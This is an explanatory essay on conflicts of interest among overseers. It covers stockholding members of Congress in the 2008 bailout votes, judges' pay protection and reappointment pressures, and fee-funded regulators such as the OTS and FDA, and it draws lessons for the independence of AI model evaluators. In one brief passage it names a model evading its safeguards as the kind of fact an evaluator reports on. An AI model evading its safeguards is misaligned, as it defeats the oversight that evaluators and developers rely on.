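Wealth may still make a difference to Republicans. Only two of the 13 bills would have increased inequality, so nobody could score above 2, and the average Republican was already at 1.3. That left little room for rich Republicans to differ from poorer ones. The finding about Democrats also has a weakness, because Kraus and Callaghan accounted for party, race and gender but not for members' districts, and rich Democrats may tend to represent richer voters.

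### Shares in the companies Congress rescued

Total wealth is a crude measure of a politician's interests, because two people with $5 million each may want different things from the government. The financial crisis of 2008 allowed a more precise test. On September 29 the House voted 228 to 205 against a $700 billion plan to rescue financial institutions. It passed an amended version four days later.

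Tahoun and Van Lent (2019), in *The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and Government Intervention in the Economy*, found from disclosure forms that 126 of 434 members owned shares in banks, savings institutions or life insurers. They estimated that a shareholder had a 67% chance of voting for the rescue the first time, compared with 41% for a non-shareholder. When they matched shareholders with non-shareholders of the same party who had received similar donations from financial firms and faced similar opposition at home to the rescue, the shareholders were still about 12 percentage points more likely to vote yes.

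This needn't mean that members were protecting their savings. Shareholders may have understood the crisis better because they were watching their own investments fall, or may always have thought banks especially important. Tahoun and Van Lent tried several ways of separating these explanations.

They first looked at 56 members who had owned financial shares in earlier years but held none at the start of 2008. If a general belief in banks explained the votes, these former shareholders should also have been more likely to support the rescue, but they were no more likely to do so than other members. This is useful evidence against that explanation, though some of them may have sold because they had lost faith in banks. Next they checked seven House votes from 2007 on other subjects, including trade, and found no consistent link between owning financial shares and how members voted.

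Their most inventive test used the pension plans of members' spouses. Members are unlikely to have chosen a spouse's pension because of their own views on banking policy, and nobody controls a plan's returns. Among the 84 members whose spouses disclosed a plan, members were about 23% more likely to support the rescue in the first vote if the plan had lost money. This makes belief in banks a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out better information, because a household that has just lost money knows first-hand how bad the crisis is. Tahoun and Van Lent concede that only a random allocation of shares could settle the question.

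In the second vote, among members whose voters strongly opposed the rescue, 76% of shareholders were likely to support it, compared with 44% of non-shareholders. That gap of 32 points compares with 13 points elsewhere, though the difference between the two gaps is only borderline statistically significant. If the difference is real, members' personal stakes mattered most where their voters opposed the rescue.

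Peterson and Grose (2020), in *The Private Interests of Public Officials*, studied five House votes on financial regulation and company rescues, using more than 100,000 assets coded by hand. They compared a member who owned no shares in the companies most affected with one whose holding was one standard deviation above the average.

| House vote | Shares counted | Change in the chance of voting yes |
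|---|---|---|
| Allowing banks and insurers to merge, 1999 | Citicorp and Travelers | Up 1.1 points |
| Deregulating derivatives, 2000 | Five large banks | No significant effect |
| Financial rescue, first vote, 2008 | Financial firms that failed or had to restructure | Up 5 points |
| Financial rescue, second vote, 2008 | The same firms | Up 5 points |
| Rescue of carmakers, 2008 | General Motors and Ford | Up 8 points |

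These effects are smaller than the 12 points in Tahoun and Van Lent's matched comparison, but the two studies counted different shares. Peterson and Grose also used a lenient test of significance, and only their carmaker result would pass the usual one (two-sided, at the 5% level). They describe all their findings as associations because legislators' investments aren't assigned at random. They also mention a 1983 study by Welch and Peters that found no direct effect of farm investments on farm votes.

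Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that members who owned the affected shares voted differently in 2008, though probably not through deliberate calculation.

 

The 126 shareholders together owned between $23.3 million and $74.5 million of financial shares, an average of roughly $185,000 to $590,000 each. A tenth of that is $18,500 to $59,000. A single member's vote was unlikely to decide the outcome, so the expected financial gain from voting yes was a small fraction of that tenth. It seems more likely that owning the shares affected which arguments members found convincing. If so, they may have been sincere, and asking them to examine their motives would have achieved little.

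### When a company's director wins a seat

Close elections come nearest to an experiment. Candidates who narrowly win are probably much like those who narrowly lose, so chance largely decides who takes office. *Businesspeople in Elected Office* (Szakonyi, 2018) uses this comparison to study 2,703 Russian firms whose directors ran for subnational legislatures between 2004 and 2013. Winning a seat raised the revenue of the director's firm by 60% and its profitability by 15% over one term.

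This is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the studies of Congress, because the firms whose directors won and those whose directors lost should have been alike before the election. But Szakonyi measured what happened to the firms, not how their directors voted, and a legislator can also help a firm through contacts with officials. The result strictly applies only to close races, and it may not carry over to countries with less corruption. In India, state-level politicians gained more from office where people perceived more corruption, according to Fisman and colleagues (2014), whom Bastos cites in a study of whether Brazilian mayors profit from office.

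American firms also seem to benefit when their executives win office. Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Zhang (2020), in *Executives in Politics*, found that the share of federal elected offices held by business executives rose from 13.3% in 1980 to 22.6% in 2018. When an executive won, the firm's shares rose by 1.4% more than expected within three days, worth about $200 million for an average firm in the sample. Other firms in the same industry also gained. These share price gains reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong.

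The three researchers pointed out in ProMarket that the gains were larger for firms in which the politician held more shares, which wouldn't happen if executives were simply making better economic policy for everyone. Business politicians were also more likely than their opponents to fund their own campaigns, so some of the candidates best able to say they don't need donors brought a large financial interest of their own into office.

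### What an overseer owns

What an overseer owns can matter more than how much they own. Suppose a critical report cuts an AI company's share price by 10%. An evaluator with $10 million in government bonds loses nothing, while one with $400,000 in the company's shares loses $40,000. Wealth may still make a bribe less tempting to the first evaluator, but the second one's investments create a conflict of interest.

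The research on Congress gives some reason to go further than Anthropic's criterion on equity. Tahoun and Van Lent's pension results support extending it to spouses, and the industry-wide gains in *Executives in Politics* support extending it to shares in competitors. Those shares could bias an evaluator in either direction, because bad news about one company may help its rivals or may bring regulation that hurts them all.

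Peterson has suggested that members of Congress move their money from individual shares into mutual funds or a blind trust, according to NC State University's *Study Suggests Financial Holdings Influenced Key Votes For House Lawmakers*. A fund that owns hundreds of companies would greatly reduce, but not eliminate, an evaluator's stake in any one of them. Peterson and Grose found some links between members' general exposure to the stock market and their votes, but these were less consistent than the links with particular companies.

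Peterson and Grose worry that a ban on owning shares would deter good candidates from running for Congress. A similar ban could deter good candidates from AI evaluation, where some of the people with the right skills may have earned shares by working at an AI company. Letting them sell before they start, with a waiting period if necessary, would probably deter fewer of them than permanently barring anyone who has ever held shares.

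The comparison between legislators and evaluators is limited because legislators are supposed to represent interests, and there is often no correct vote. A legislator who farms and votes for farm subsidies may be doing what a rural district wants, and members with bank shares may have been right to support the 2008 rescue. An evaluator reports on facts, such as whether a model evaded its safeguards, and the evaluator's investments should not affect the answer. Other people can also sometimes repeat the test, so a biased evaluator faces a risk of exposure that a legislator doesn't.

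In other respects, an evaluator's own interests may have more effect than a legislator's. Party explains much of how members of Congress vote, which leaves less room for personal interests, and one vote among 435 rarely decides anything. An evaluator has no party whip, and a single report could delay a product or move a share price. Peterson and Grose also argue that legislators follow their own finances more on complex matters, where voters struggle to hold them to account. Few outsiders can check a confidential evaluation of an AI model, so the modest effects found in Congress could easily understate the risk with evaluators.

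## Do protected or higher salaries make judges and officials harder to influence?

Congress sets the pay of American federal judges, who often have to decide whether Congress has broken the law. The US Constitution lets these judges keep their posts "during good Behaviour", which in practice means for life, and lets Congress raise their salaries but not reduce them while they serve. Alexander Hamilton defended this arrangement in *The Federalist Papers No. 79* in 1788, arguing that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will".

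Hamilton thought a fixed salary was the second most useful protection for judges, after "permanency in office". Federal judges have both, so it is hard to test his ranking by studying them. Most state judges face some kind of election, and others need a governor or legislature to reappoint them, so their votes in cases are better evidence of what happens when a judge's job is at risk.

### A salary Congress may not cut

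English judges gained similar protection after the abuses of the Stuart kings. The Act of Settlement of 1701 provided that judges would hold office during good behaviour and receive fixed salaries. Judges in the American colonies had the same security until 1761, when the king made them serve only as long as he wished. The Declaration of Independence listed this among the colonists' grievances.

The men who drafted the Constitution in 1787 first agreed that Congress should not be able to raise or cut a judge's pay. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Will* (1980) recounts how Gouverneur Morris persuaded them to allow raises, because inflation could make a fixed salary inadequate. James Madison worried that judges would defer to Congress whenever it was considering a raise, and suggested tying salaries to the price of wheat or something else of lasting value. Morris objected that the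 value of wheat could change too. Under the final Constitution, Congress cannot punish judges by cutting their pay, but it can still reward them with raises.

High inflation tested this compromise in the 1970s. Congress had linked the salaries of judges, its own members and senior executive officials to the yearly pay adjustment for other federal employees. Then, four years in a row, it passed laws to stop or reduce the adjustment for these groups, and thirteen federal district judges sued.

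| Raise due | Size | When the president signed the law against it | Supreme Court's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1976 | 4.8% | October 1, later on the day it took effect | Judges keep the raise |
| October 1977 | 7.1% | July 11 | Congress may cancel it |
| October 1978 | 5.5% | September 30, the day before | Congress may postpone it |
| October 1979 | 12.9%, including the postponed 5.5% | October 12 | Judges keep the raise |

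The Court decided that Congress can't take back a raise once it has taken effect. The president signed the 1978 law on September 30, just in time to stop a raise, but signed the 1976 law on October 1, a few hours after that year's raise had taken effect. The 1976 freeze was invalid for judges even though it also covered members of Congress and senior officials, whose pay had no constitutional protection. The judges didn't have to prove that Congress wanted to punish them, which makes the rule much easier to enforce, since a legislature can nearly always give a respectable reason for saving money.

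The rule offers less protection against inflation. When Congress cancelled the 1977 raise, district judges earning $54,500 each lost about $3,900 a year. The cancellation was lawful because Congress acted in July, before the raise took effect. Congress now has somewhat less room to do this. According to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, it may still cancel a future raise but may not repeal a definite commitment to automatic cost-of-living adjustments. In *Beer v. United States*, the Federal Circuit, an appeals court, overruled its own earlier decision that had let Congress withdraw adjustments it had promised in 1989.

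Taxes also leave a judge with less money. In *United States v. Hatter* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court considered two taxes that Congress had extended to federal employees in the early 1980s. It allowed the government to collect the tax for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, from judges already in office because most other workers paid it too. Congress would have to tax millions of other people to put pressure on judges this way, so the Court thought the chance of such a disguised attack was "virtually nonexistent".

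The other tax paid for Social Security, the public pension system. Congress had let about 96% of current federal employees stay out of the system and let most of the rest join at no extra cost. Almost all of those who had to pay more were federal judges, who lost about $2,000 a year. Most of them gained little in return, because they had already qualified for a pension through earlier jobs. The government argued that nobody had shown any intent to intimidate judges, but the Court ruled for the judges. It also rejected the argument that a general pay rise in 1984 had made up for the loss, because Congress had meant that raise to offset inflation.

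Both cases raised conflicts of interest for judges. Every federal judge who might have heard *Will* had money at stake, so the Court relied on the Rule of Necessity, an old doctrine under which a judge with an interest must still hear a case if nobody else can. At an earlier stage of *Hatter*, so many justices were disqualified that the Court couldn't assemble the six it needed, but by 2001 seven of the nine no longer had a financial stake. The judges lost on two of the four raises in *Will* and on Medicare in *Hatter*, which is mildly reassuring, but whoever enforces a protected salary may also benefit from it.

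These rulings establish what Congress may not do, but they provide almost no evidence that protected pay changes how judges decide ordinary cases, because there are no otherwise similar federal judges without that protection to compare them with.

### Judges paid only when they convict

A ban on pay cuts would do little to keep a judge impartial if the judge's income depends on the verdict. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927) concerned such a judge, the mayor of North College Hill, a village of 1,104 people. During Prohibition, Ohio let village mayors try liquor cases from anywhere in their county without a jury. This mayor's county included Cincinnati and had more than half a million residents.

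The mayor convicted a man named Tumey of possessing liquor, fined him $100 and collected $12 in costs for hearing the case. The mayor would have received nothing for an acquittal. Between May 11 and the end of December 1923, he earned $696.35 from liquor cases, on top of his regular salary.

The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the procedure offered a "possible temptation to the average man" to forget how much proof a conviction requires. It didn't ask whether the $12 had swayed this particular mayor, and it accepted that some mayors would ignore such a sum. The Court's test is better for designing an overseer's pay than Carpenter and Moss's test of capture, because it doesn't require anyone to prove a bad motive or wait for a bad decision.

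Even if the village had doubled the mayor's salary, a conviction would still have paid the mayor $12 more than an acquittal. Higher pay also couldn't deter the mayor through fear of losing the job, because the fee was legal and there was nothing to detect. In the honesty condition, the fee is a benefit that the overseer is certain to keep.

Other people also made money from convictions. Detectives and deputy marshals received 15% of each fine they helped to bring in, and the prosecutor received 10%. The village shared the fines with the state and spent some of its share on repairs and improvements. When a majority of the village's voters petitioned against the arrangement, the mayor replied that he would continue "the Liquor Court" if the village needed the money. Even a mayor who didn't care about the $12 might therefore have convicted people to raise money for the village, and the Court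 treated this as a second reason to reverse the verdict.

A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a conviction by another Ohio mayor in *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928). This mayor had only judicial duties and received the same salary whatever the verdict. The salary came from a general fund that included fines from the mayor's own court, but other commissioners set the amount, and the Court thought the link between the fines and the salary was too remote to suggest bias. Overseers can therefore be paid with money that came from the people they judge, provided that no single decision noticeably affects their income.

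England had tried a different solution, requiring its justices of the peace, who heard minor cases, to be knights, esquires or landed gentlemen. For hundreds of years they seem to have received no pay for court work, and they paid fees on taking office. This resembles Becker and Stigler's entry fee, but without the high wage that was supposed to follow.

English courts recognized that justices with private means could still have financial interests. In one case, two justices ordered a poor person removed from a parish, but the order was void because one of them lived there and was liable for the local tax that supported the poor. That justice was presumably well off but still had a small stake in the outcome, much like the members of Congress who owned bank shares in 2008.

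Courts were more divided about officials who weren't judges. Ohio's county auditors earned a 4% fee for adding property that owners had left off the tax list. In a case that *Tumey* discusses, the Ohio court allowed the fee, partly because the taxpayer could have a court reconsider the whole matter. A federal court reached the opposite conclusion. Such a commission gives an official a reason to look harder for missing property, but also to add property that isn't taxable. The harm depends largely on whether an independent court really reconsiders the decision. Tumey couldn't get that kind of review, because higher courts could overturn the mayor's view of the evidence only if it was plainly unsupported.

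### When somebody else decides whether a judge stays

A governor can punish a judge whose term is about to end by refusing to reappoint the judge, which ends the whole salary without a pay cut. Even the federal rule protects pay only while a judge remains in office, so it would protect federal judges far less if they served short, renewable terms.

American states have several ways of keeping or replacing their judges. *Are Appointed Judges Strategic Too?* (Shepherd, 2009) used these differences to study this pressure in virtually every state supreme court decision from 1995 to 1998, covering more than 28,000 cases and 470 justices. It compared each system with the mildest form of election, a yes-or-no vote on a judge who has no opponent. Only about 1% of judges lose such votes.

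Judges who needed a governor to reappoint them were 7 percentage points more likely to vote for a litigant from the executive branch. Judges who needed the legislature to reappoint them were 8 points more likely to vote for a litigant from the executive branch and 40 points more likely to vote for one from the legislature, although the 40-point figure comes from a sample of only 349 votes across all systems. Judges with permanent tenure showed no statistically significant tendency in either direction.

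Judges in states that reappoint them may side with the government because those states choose people who trust it or have laws that favour it. Shepherd therefore looked at timing, and found that judges who depended on a governor for reappointment became about 1.7 percentage points more likely to support the executive branch with each year that reappointment drew closer. This pattern fits concern about reappointment better than gratitude for the original appointment, which should be strongest at the start of a term.

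Another test looked at judges who were close to compulsory retirement and couldn't serve another term. If the bias came from judges voting to keep their jobs, these judges should not have shown it.

| Who decides whether judges stay | Extra support for the executive branch, all judges (points) | Judges in their last term (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Governor | 7 | 5, not significant |
| Legislature | 8 | 12 |
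| Voters, in partisan elections | 6 | 0.5, not significant |
| Voters, in nonpartisan elections | 3, not significant | 3, not significant |

Shepherd concludes that the desire to stay in office was the main influence on judges who faced governors and partisan elections. The figures for partisan elections fit this well, but those for governors are less convincing. The estimate for governors fell only from 7 points to 5, and it lost statistical significance mainly because the sample shrank from nearly 16,000 votes to fewer than 1,600. The estimates for last-term judges are so imprecise that removing the pressure to stay in office could have a large effect or almost none.

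Judges chosen by legislatures kept favouring the executive branch in their last term. Shepherd attributes this to political loyalty. If so, job security came too late to make much difference, because the legislature had already chosen people who shared its outlook. Guaranteed funding could likewise make little difference to an AI evaluator if the companies it tests had chosen its leaders.

*The Influence of Retention Politics on Judges' Voting* (Shepherd, 2009), a companion study of the same period, found that judges tended to follow Republican policy when Republicans would decide whether they stayed in office, and voted more liberally when Democrats would. The pattern was strongest in partisan elections. Judges' votes also changed when the political preferences of those deciding their future changed, which is hard to explain by how the judges were originally chosen. Judges with permanent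 tenure and those in their last term did not respond to the same pressures.

### Campaign money and the last term

Elected judges may also need money to keep their jobs. In Shepherd's *Justice at Risk* (2013), judges who faced partisan elections sided with businesses in 59% of their votes in business cases, compared with 46% for appointed judges and 49% for those in nonpartisan elections. The gap was wider among Republican judges (65% against 50%) than among Democrats (51% against 43%). These raw figures don't prove much, since states with partisan elections may have different laws or different kinds of cases.

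*The Partisan Price of Justice* (Kang and Shepherd, 2011) used four years of cases from every state supreme court and found that elected judges were more likely to vote in favour of businesses if they had received more campaign money from business groups. The relationship was statistically significant only for partisan elections. *Money, Politics, and Impartial Justice* (Shepherd, 2009) found similar links for contributions from labour groups, doctors, insurance companies and lawyers.

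As with members of Congress, there are two possible explanations. Donors may back candidates who already agree with them, or judges may favour donors whose money they will need for their next campaign. Removing the need for donations would make judges more independent only if the second explanation is true.

Compulsory retirement again lets researchers separate the two. Judges in their last term raised money and won elections like everyone else, but they no longer need donors. In their 2023 book *Free to Judge*, Kang and Shepherd compared these judges with colleagues who could still run. The link between contributions and judges' votes was one-half to two-thirds weaker for the last-term judges. Kang and Shepherd controlled for other differences, but judges near retirement may still differ from younger ones in unmeasured ways.

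A newer study, *Free to Judge Revisited* (Kang and Shepherd, 2025), avoids this problem by comparing judges' votes with their own earlier votes. It covers 31 justices in eight states who reached the retirement age between 2000 and 2023. Kang and Shepherd collected votes from each justice's last two terms, in almost 6,900 cases between a business and either an individual or a government body. They measured how closely the votes followed the share of campaign contributions that came from business.

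While justices could still run for re-election, each extra percentage point of business money was associated with a 0.53-point increase in the chance of a vote for the business. In their last term, when they could not run again, the increase was 0.45 points, about 15% smaller. It did not shrink further as retirement approached.

Kang and Shepherd present this as confirmation of their book. The difference is in the same direction and statistically significant, but 15% is far less than one-half to two-thirds. The newer study has the better design, so the larger figures probably reflect, in part, differences between the judges. About 85% of the link between money and votes remained when judges no longer needed the money. Most of that may reflect donors' skill in picking sympathetic judges, though gratitude and habit could also contribute.

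The effect on actual decisions is small. The average justice in the sample received about 31% of their contributions from business. If the relationship is roughly linear, re-election pressure shifted this justice's votes by two or three cases in every hundred, compared with a justice who received nothing from business. Kang and Shepherd point out that many of the cases mattered only to the company involved, so the effect may be larger in the cases donors care about.

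The study may also underestimate the pressure. For each justice's last term, it used contributions from the election just before that term, when well-informed donors already knew that the justice couldn't run again. Those donors had more reason to support a candidate whose views they shared and less reason to buy future goodwill. This would strengthen the link between money and votes in the last term and hide some of the gain in independence.

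The gain seems to be larger in disputes over elections, where judges tend to favour their own party more when it gives them more money. The American Constitution Society's *Partisan Justice* reports that this influence "largely disappears" for judges in their last term. The result may not apply to business cases, because parties and business groups want different things from judges.

Kang and Shepherd propose that state justices serve a single long term, so that they never have to run for re-election. Their evidence comes from judges who were about to retire at around 70. A judge who finishes a single term at 55 may still want a job at a law firm or a higher post in government. Without election pressure, that judge could give more weight to what the next employer wants. The same risk applies to an AI evaluator on a long, non-renewable contract if its staff are in their thirties and could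 work at the companies they test.

### What a larger salary can do

None of these studies of last-term judges tests the effect of pay levels. Ash and MacLeod (2015) come closer in *Intrinsic Motivation in Public Service*, which examines what happened when states changed judges' working conditions, including their salaries. They used published decisions by all 1,636 judges who served on state supreme courts between 1947 and 1994.

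Judges wrote better-researched opinions that other judges cited more often when they had higher salaries, when a new appeals court took over part of their work, or when they faced weaker electoral demands. The effects were strongest where judges had more freedom to choose their cases. Judges performed worse when they were up for election, and Ash and MacLeod suggest that campaigning took time away from judging.

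Ash and MacLeod think judges already want to do good work and produce more of it when they have the time. This gives a reason to pay overseers well besides making them afraid to lose a good job. But the study measured the quality of opinions, and a carefully researched opinion can still lean towards a donor or a governor. Other judges may cite it because it makes the best case for that side. Better work may make bias easier to spot, since a full explanation gives readers more to check, but we can't tell from citations whether this happened.

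Salary can also affect who becomes a judge. In *Will*, the U.S. Supreme Court argued that protected pay helps attract able lawyers, who usually give up a larger income in private practice. To these lawyers, the guarantee may matter as much as the amount, because they would have good reason to hesitate to leave a successful practice if their new salary could be cut after an unpopular ruling.

A raise directly protects against bribery or pressure, though, only if somebody is likely to catch the biased decision, and bias in judges is very hard to catch. Kang and Shepherd needed thousands of votes to detect a shift of a few cases in a hundred, and they still couldn't tell which votes the money had changed. A judge who leans slightly towards a donor therefore runs almost no risk of being exposed by any single ruling.

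Under Becker and Stigler's condition, deterring a $1,000 favour with a 1% chance of detection would require a $99,000 salary premium. No government would pay that much for every small favour a judge could do, so it makes more sense to remove the source of the favour by ending re-election or banning fees that depend on the verdict.

Higher salaries are more promising for officials whose work someone else can repeat. If a county auditor adds a barn to the tax list, another official can visit the property and check that it exists. A raise would give the auditor something to lose if the entry is false, as long as the second official has no share in the commission and the auditor can't lose the job for an honest valuation.

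## Do regulators with their own income resist the firms they oversee?

The source of an agency's funding matters as well as its officials' salaries. A bank examiner with good pay and a secure post may still have a superior who worries that the bank under inspection provides a tenth of the agency's income. Regulators raise their income in several ways, and the method affects who can cut it.

| Source of income | Who can reduce it |
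|---|---|
| A yearly grant from the legislature (an appropriation) | The legislature, every year, simply by voting for less |
| Fees from firms that may choose another regulator | Any large firm, by leaving |
| Fees or a levy on firms that have no other regulator | The legislature, or whoever approves the rate or the budget |
| Money from a central bank | The legislature, by changing the law, and sometimes the agency's own head, by not asking for the money |

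The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that half of all regulators are funded by fees alone, and that this is especially common among water regulators. A water company can't move its pipes, so it can hardly avoid the fee. GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for the US Congress, notes that fees can provide a stable income, but that some agencies can spend what they collect only if Congress appropriates it. Those agencies still depend on Congress for their money, even though they look self-funded on paper.

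### When a bank can choose its regulator

American banks can partly choose their regulator through the type of charter, or licence, they hold. In November 2006 Countrywide Financial, the biggest mortgage lender in the United States, announced that it wanted to become a federal savings bank. This would move it from supervision by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) to supervision by only the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which specialised in savings banks, or "thrifts". Countrywide said it wanted to work with one regulator instead of two. The Los Angeles Times' *Countrywide seeks to become savings bank* (2006) added that national banks faced stricter guidelines on capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses.

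Countrywide switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in the spring of 2007. According to a 2008 newspaper story, *Regulator failed to rein in banks' risky practices*, the company had felt under pressure from its existing regulators, and the OTS had promised more flexible oversight of its mortgage lending. The OTS lived on fees from the firms it supervised and competed with other agencies for the largest of them, so it had a financial reason to attract Countrywide. The economist Dean Baker says outright in *Post Uncovers Countrywide's Regulator Shopping* that the lender moved to avoid scrutiny. Countrywide's own explanation could also be true, since dealing with one regulator is easier than dealing with two.

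By November 2008 the government had seized three of the largest institutions under the OTS, including IndyMac and Washington Mutual. The OTS can't take much of the blame for Countrywide's bad mortgages, because Countrywide made many of them before it came under the agency's oversight. Washington Mutual is a more revealing case. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate report, describes a May 2007 email in which the OTS director, John Reich, cancelled lunch with a colleague to have lunch with the bank's chief executive, and called the bank "my largest constituent". The word suggests that Reich felt he needed the bank's support, though the email doesn't show that this affected any particular decision. A former OTS regulator who later worked for Washington Mutual said the agency's oversight was "by far the softest" of any federal bank regulator's.

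GAO found that less than 2% of banks switched between federal and state charters from 1990 to 2004, but noted that losing one large bank could affect the budget of the OCC or a state regulator, since both depend on fees. The low figure may mean that banks rarely considered leaving, or that regulators gave them little reason to. Suppose one bank pays $20 million of the $200 million an agency collects each year, and a harsh report makes that bank 10 percentage points more likely to leave. The report then costs the agency an expected $2 million a year, enough to employ perhaps a dozen examiners. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the threat of leaving could influence a regulator for years even if no bank left.

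*Neglect and Inaction*, a report by the campaign group Center for Responsible Lending, argued that the OTS and the OCC had come to see banks as customers and hesitated to do anything that might drive them, and their fees, to a competing regulator.

Congress later provided a partial test by abolishing the OTS. In July 2011 its banks, about a tenth of all US deposit-taking institutions, moved involuntarily to the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). In *The Death of a Regulator*, Granja and Leuz (2017) compared these banks with others that lent in the same counties in the same years but kept their old supervisors. After the change, the former OTS banks recognised more losses on their loans, and more of their directors and executives left. Their new supervisors' formal agreements were also more likely to require better monitoring of collateral, better information about borrowers,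 or a check on whether senior managers were qualified.

Banks under this pressure increased their lending to small businesses by about 10% on average, without taking more risk. The increase came from banks with plenty of capital, especially those that had changed their management, while banks with below-average capital lent less. Granja and Leuz argue that the banks hadn't improved by themselves because doing so didn't raise their return on assets, since the extra interest they earned went on staff and systems. If that is right, the OTS's leniency had spared managers some effort but done little for local businesses.

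This is good evidence that the OTS was lenient, but weaker evidence that fees were the cause. The OCC was also funded by bank fees, and its examiners were stricter. It had presumably also declined to match what the OTS offered Countrywide. The two agencies differed in many other ways, including the kinds of loans they had experience with. Fees may do the most harm at a small agency with a few very large payers, because it loses the most when one of them leaves.

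### Two examiners at the same bank

Banks with state charters allow a cleaner comparison. At many of them, a state examiner and a federal one (from the Federal Reserve or the FDIC) take turns inspecting the bank on a schedule fixed by law, so neither can choose the easier banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the ratings that the two gave the same bank under the same rules.

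The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* reports that federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. A February 2012 news article, *Sumit Agarwal*, gives figures from an early draft. The Federal Reserve made 76% of the downgrades where it was the federal partner, and the FDIC made 65% where it was. State examiners made the rest.

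State regulators objected to some of the data, and to the fact that two of the four researchers worked for the Federal Reserve system, whose examiners the study found to be tougher. The second objection is fair in principle, and it would also apply to a study of AI evaluators by someone paid by an AI company. But the rotation makes it hard for a researcher to produce such a large gap by choosing convenient cases.

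What happened to the banks makes it less likely that the gap between the two examiners arose because the federal ones were needlessly harsh. The first draft, by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), reported more bank failures and more problem banks in states whose examiners were more lenient than the federal ones. Banks also admitted to more bad loans and held more capital when the federal examiner was in charge.

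Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, found that supervisors foresee most bank failures with high accuracy, so the difficulty is often in acting on what they know. They also used the rotation. For banks on a rotating schedule, it was close to chance which examiner came early in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and banks that looked troubled at that point tended to receive more scrutiny for the rest of the crisis. According to slides on the work, also called *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026), strict early supervision raised the chance of failure by 3.2 percentage points and brought failure forward by 432 days. More failures can count in a supervisor's favour because it is the supervisor's job to close a bank that can't recover, and an insolvent bank that stays open for another fourteen months can keep adding losses that its owners can't cover.

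State examiners may have been softer to protect their agencies' income, since state regulators depend on bank fees and a state bank can take its fees elsewhere by getting a national charter. In 2012 Agarwal and colleagues thought that industry capture and staff characteristics could explain some of the differences between states. By 2013 they put more weight on states' concern for the local economy and their limited resources, and found no support for the idea that examiners were trying to win jobs at banks.

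These causes call for different remedies. An examiner who goes easy on a bank because its closure would hurt the town will still do so when the agency's income is guaranteed, and an agency with too few trained staff needs more money, not just safer money. To blame the fees with any confidence, one would want to see that examiners were softest in the states with the most to lose if their largest banks left. I̶n̶ ̶t̶h̶e̶ ̶m̶e̶a̶n̶t̶i̶m̶e̶

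Alternating bank examinations between state and federal regulators looks like a useful safeguard, since a state examiner who overlooks a bad loan knows that a federal examiner will go through the same books next time.

### Drug companies and the review deadline

A drug company that wants to sell in the United States can't choose its regulator. It needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and since the early 1990s it has had to pay the agency a user fee for reviewing its application. It owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the agency, unlike the Ohio mayor who earned $12 only by convicting, doesn't have to decide a particular way to be paid.

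The weak point is that the FDA's authority to collect the fees expires every few years, and Congress has linked its renewal to how well the agency meets its review deadlines. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry. No single company can punish the agency for rejecting a drug, but the companies together influence the terms of a large part of its funding. In 2008, fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA expected to spend on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To Have Safety Problems Later*.

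The article reports a study that year by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn of 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004. Of the 97 approved within two months of a deadline, 14% later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the other 216.

That is a large difference, but it rests on about 14 drugs in one group and 6 or 7 in the other, so it would shrink quickly if a few were misclassified. Drugs with doubtful evidence may also take longer to review, and so be decided near the deadline even if nobody rushes. Still, the result is consistent with deadlines putting pressure on reviewers. A reviewer with an unanswered question and two weeks left can approve the drug, refuse it and face an angry company, or miss the target on which the agency's fees depend.

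Defenders of the fees reply that they paid for reviewers whom Congress had not been willing to pay for. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, and patients who need a good new drug gain from having it fourteen months earlier. I̲t̲

 is therefore wrong to treat speed purely as a favour to the industry. The study also tells us more about deadlines than about fees. Congress could attach the same deadlines to taxpayers' money, or let the FDA collect fees without any deadlines at all.

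The Congressional Research Service (2019) describes a bill that would have sent most agencies' fees to the Treasury's general fund and left Congress to pay for their work through yearly appropriations. This would have ended the FDA's dependence on terms agreed with drug companies, but the agency would then have depended on Congress for all of its money, and drug companies can lobby Congress too.

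### What politicians can undo

After the financial crisis, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to police how lenders treat their customers, and tried to protect it from both banks and yearly appropriations. The bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve. Its director asks for what it needs, up to a cap that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set at 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024.

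The ruling let Congress fund the bureau this way, but Congress could still cut the funding by passing an ordinary law. NIADA, a trade association of car dealers, reports that in July 2025 President Trump signed a tax and spending law that lowered the cap from 12% to 6.5%. This reduced the bureau's maximum income by nearly half.

The bureau's own leadership then stopped requesting the rest of its money. In November 2025 the bureau told a court that it expected to run out early in 2026. As Cooley's *Judge Rules CFPB's Refusal to Request Funding Violates Preliminary Injunction* explains, the law lets the bureau draw on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", and the Justice Department read this to mean profits, which the Federal Reserve did not have at the time. The acting director, Russell Vought, had said on a podcast in October that he expected to close the bureau within months. According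 to Bloomberg Government's *Full DC Circuit Will Review Trump's Bid to Dismantle CFPB*, Vought had reported that the bureau needed about $280 million for the fiscal year but had not requested any of it.

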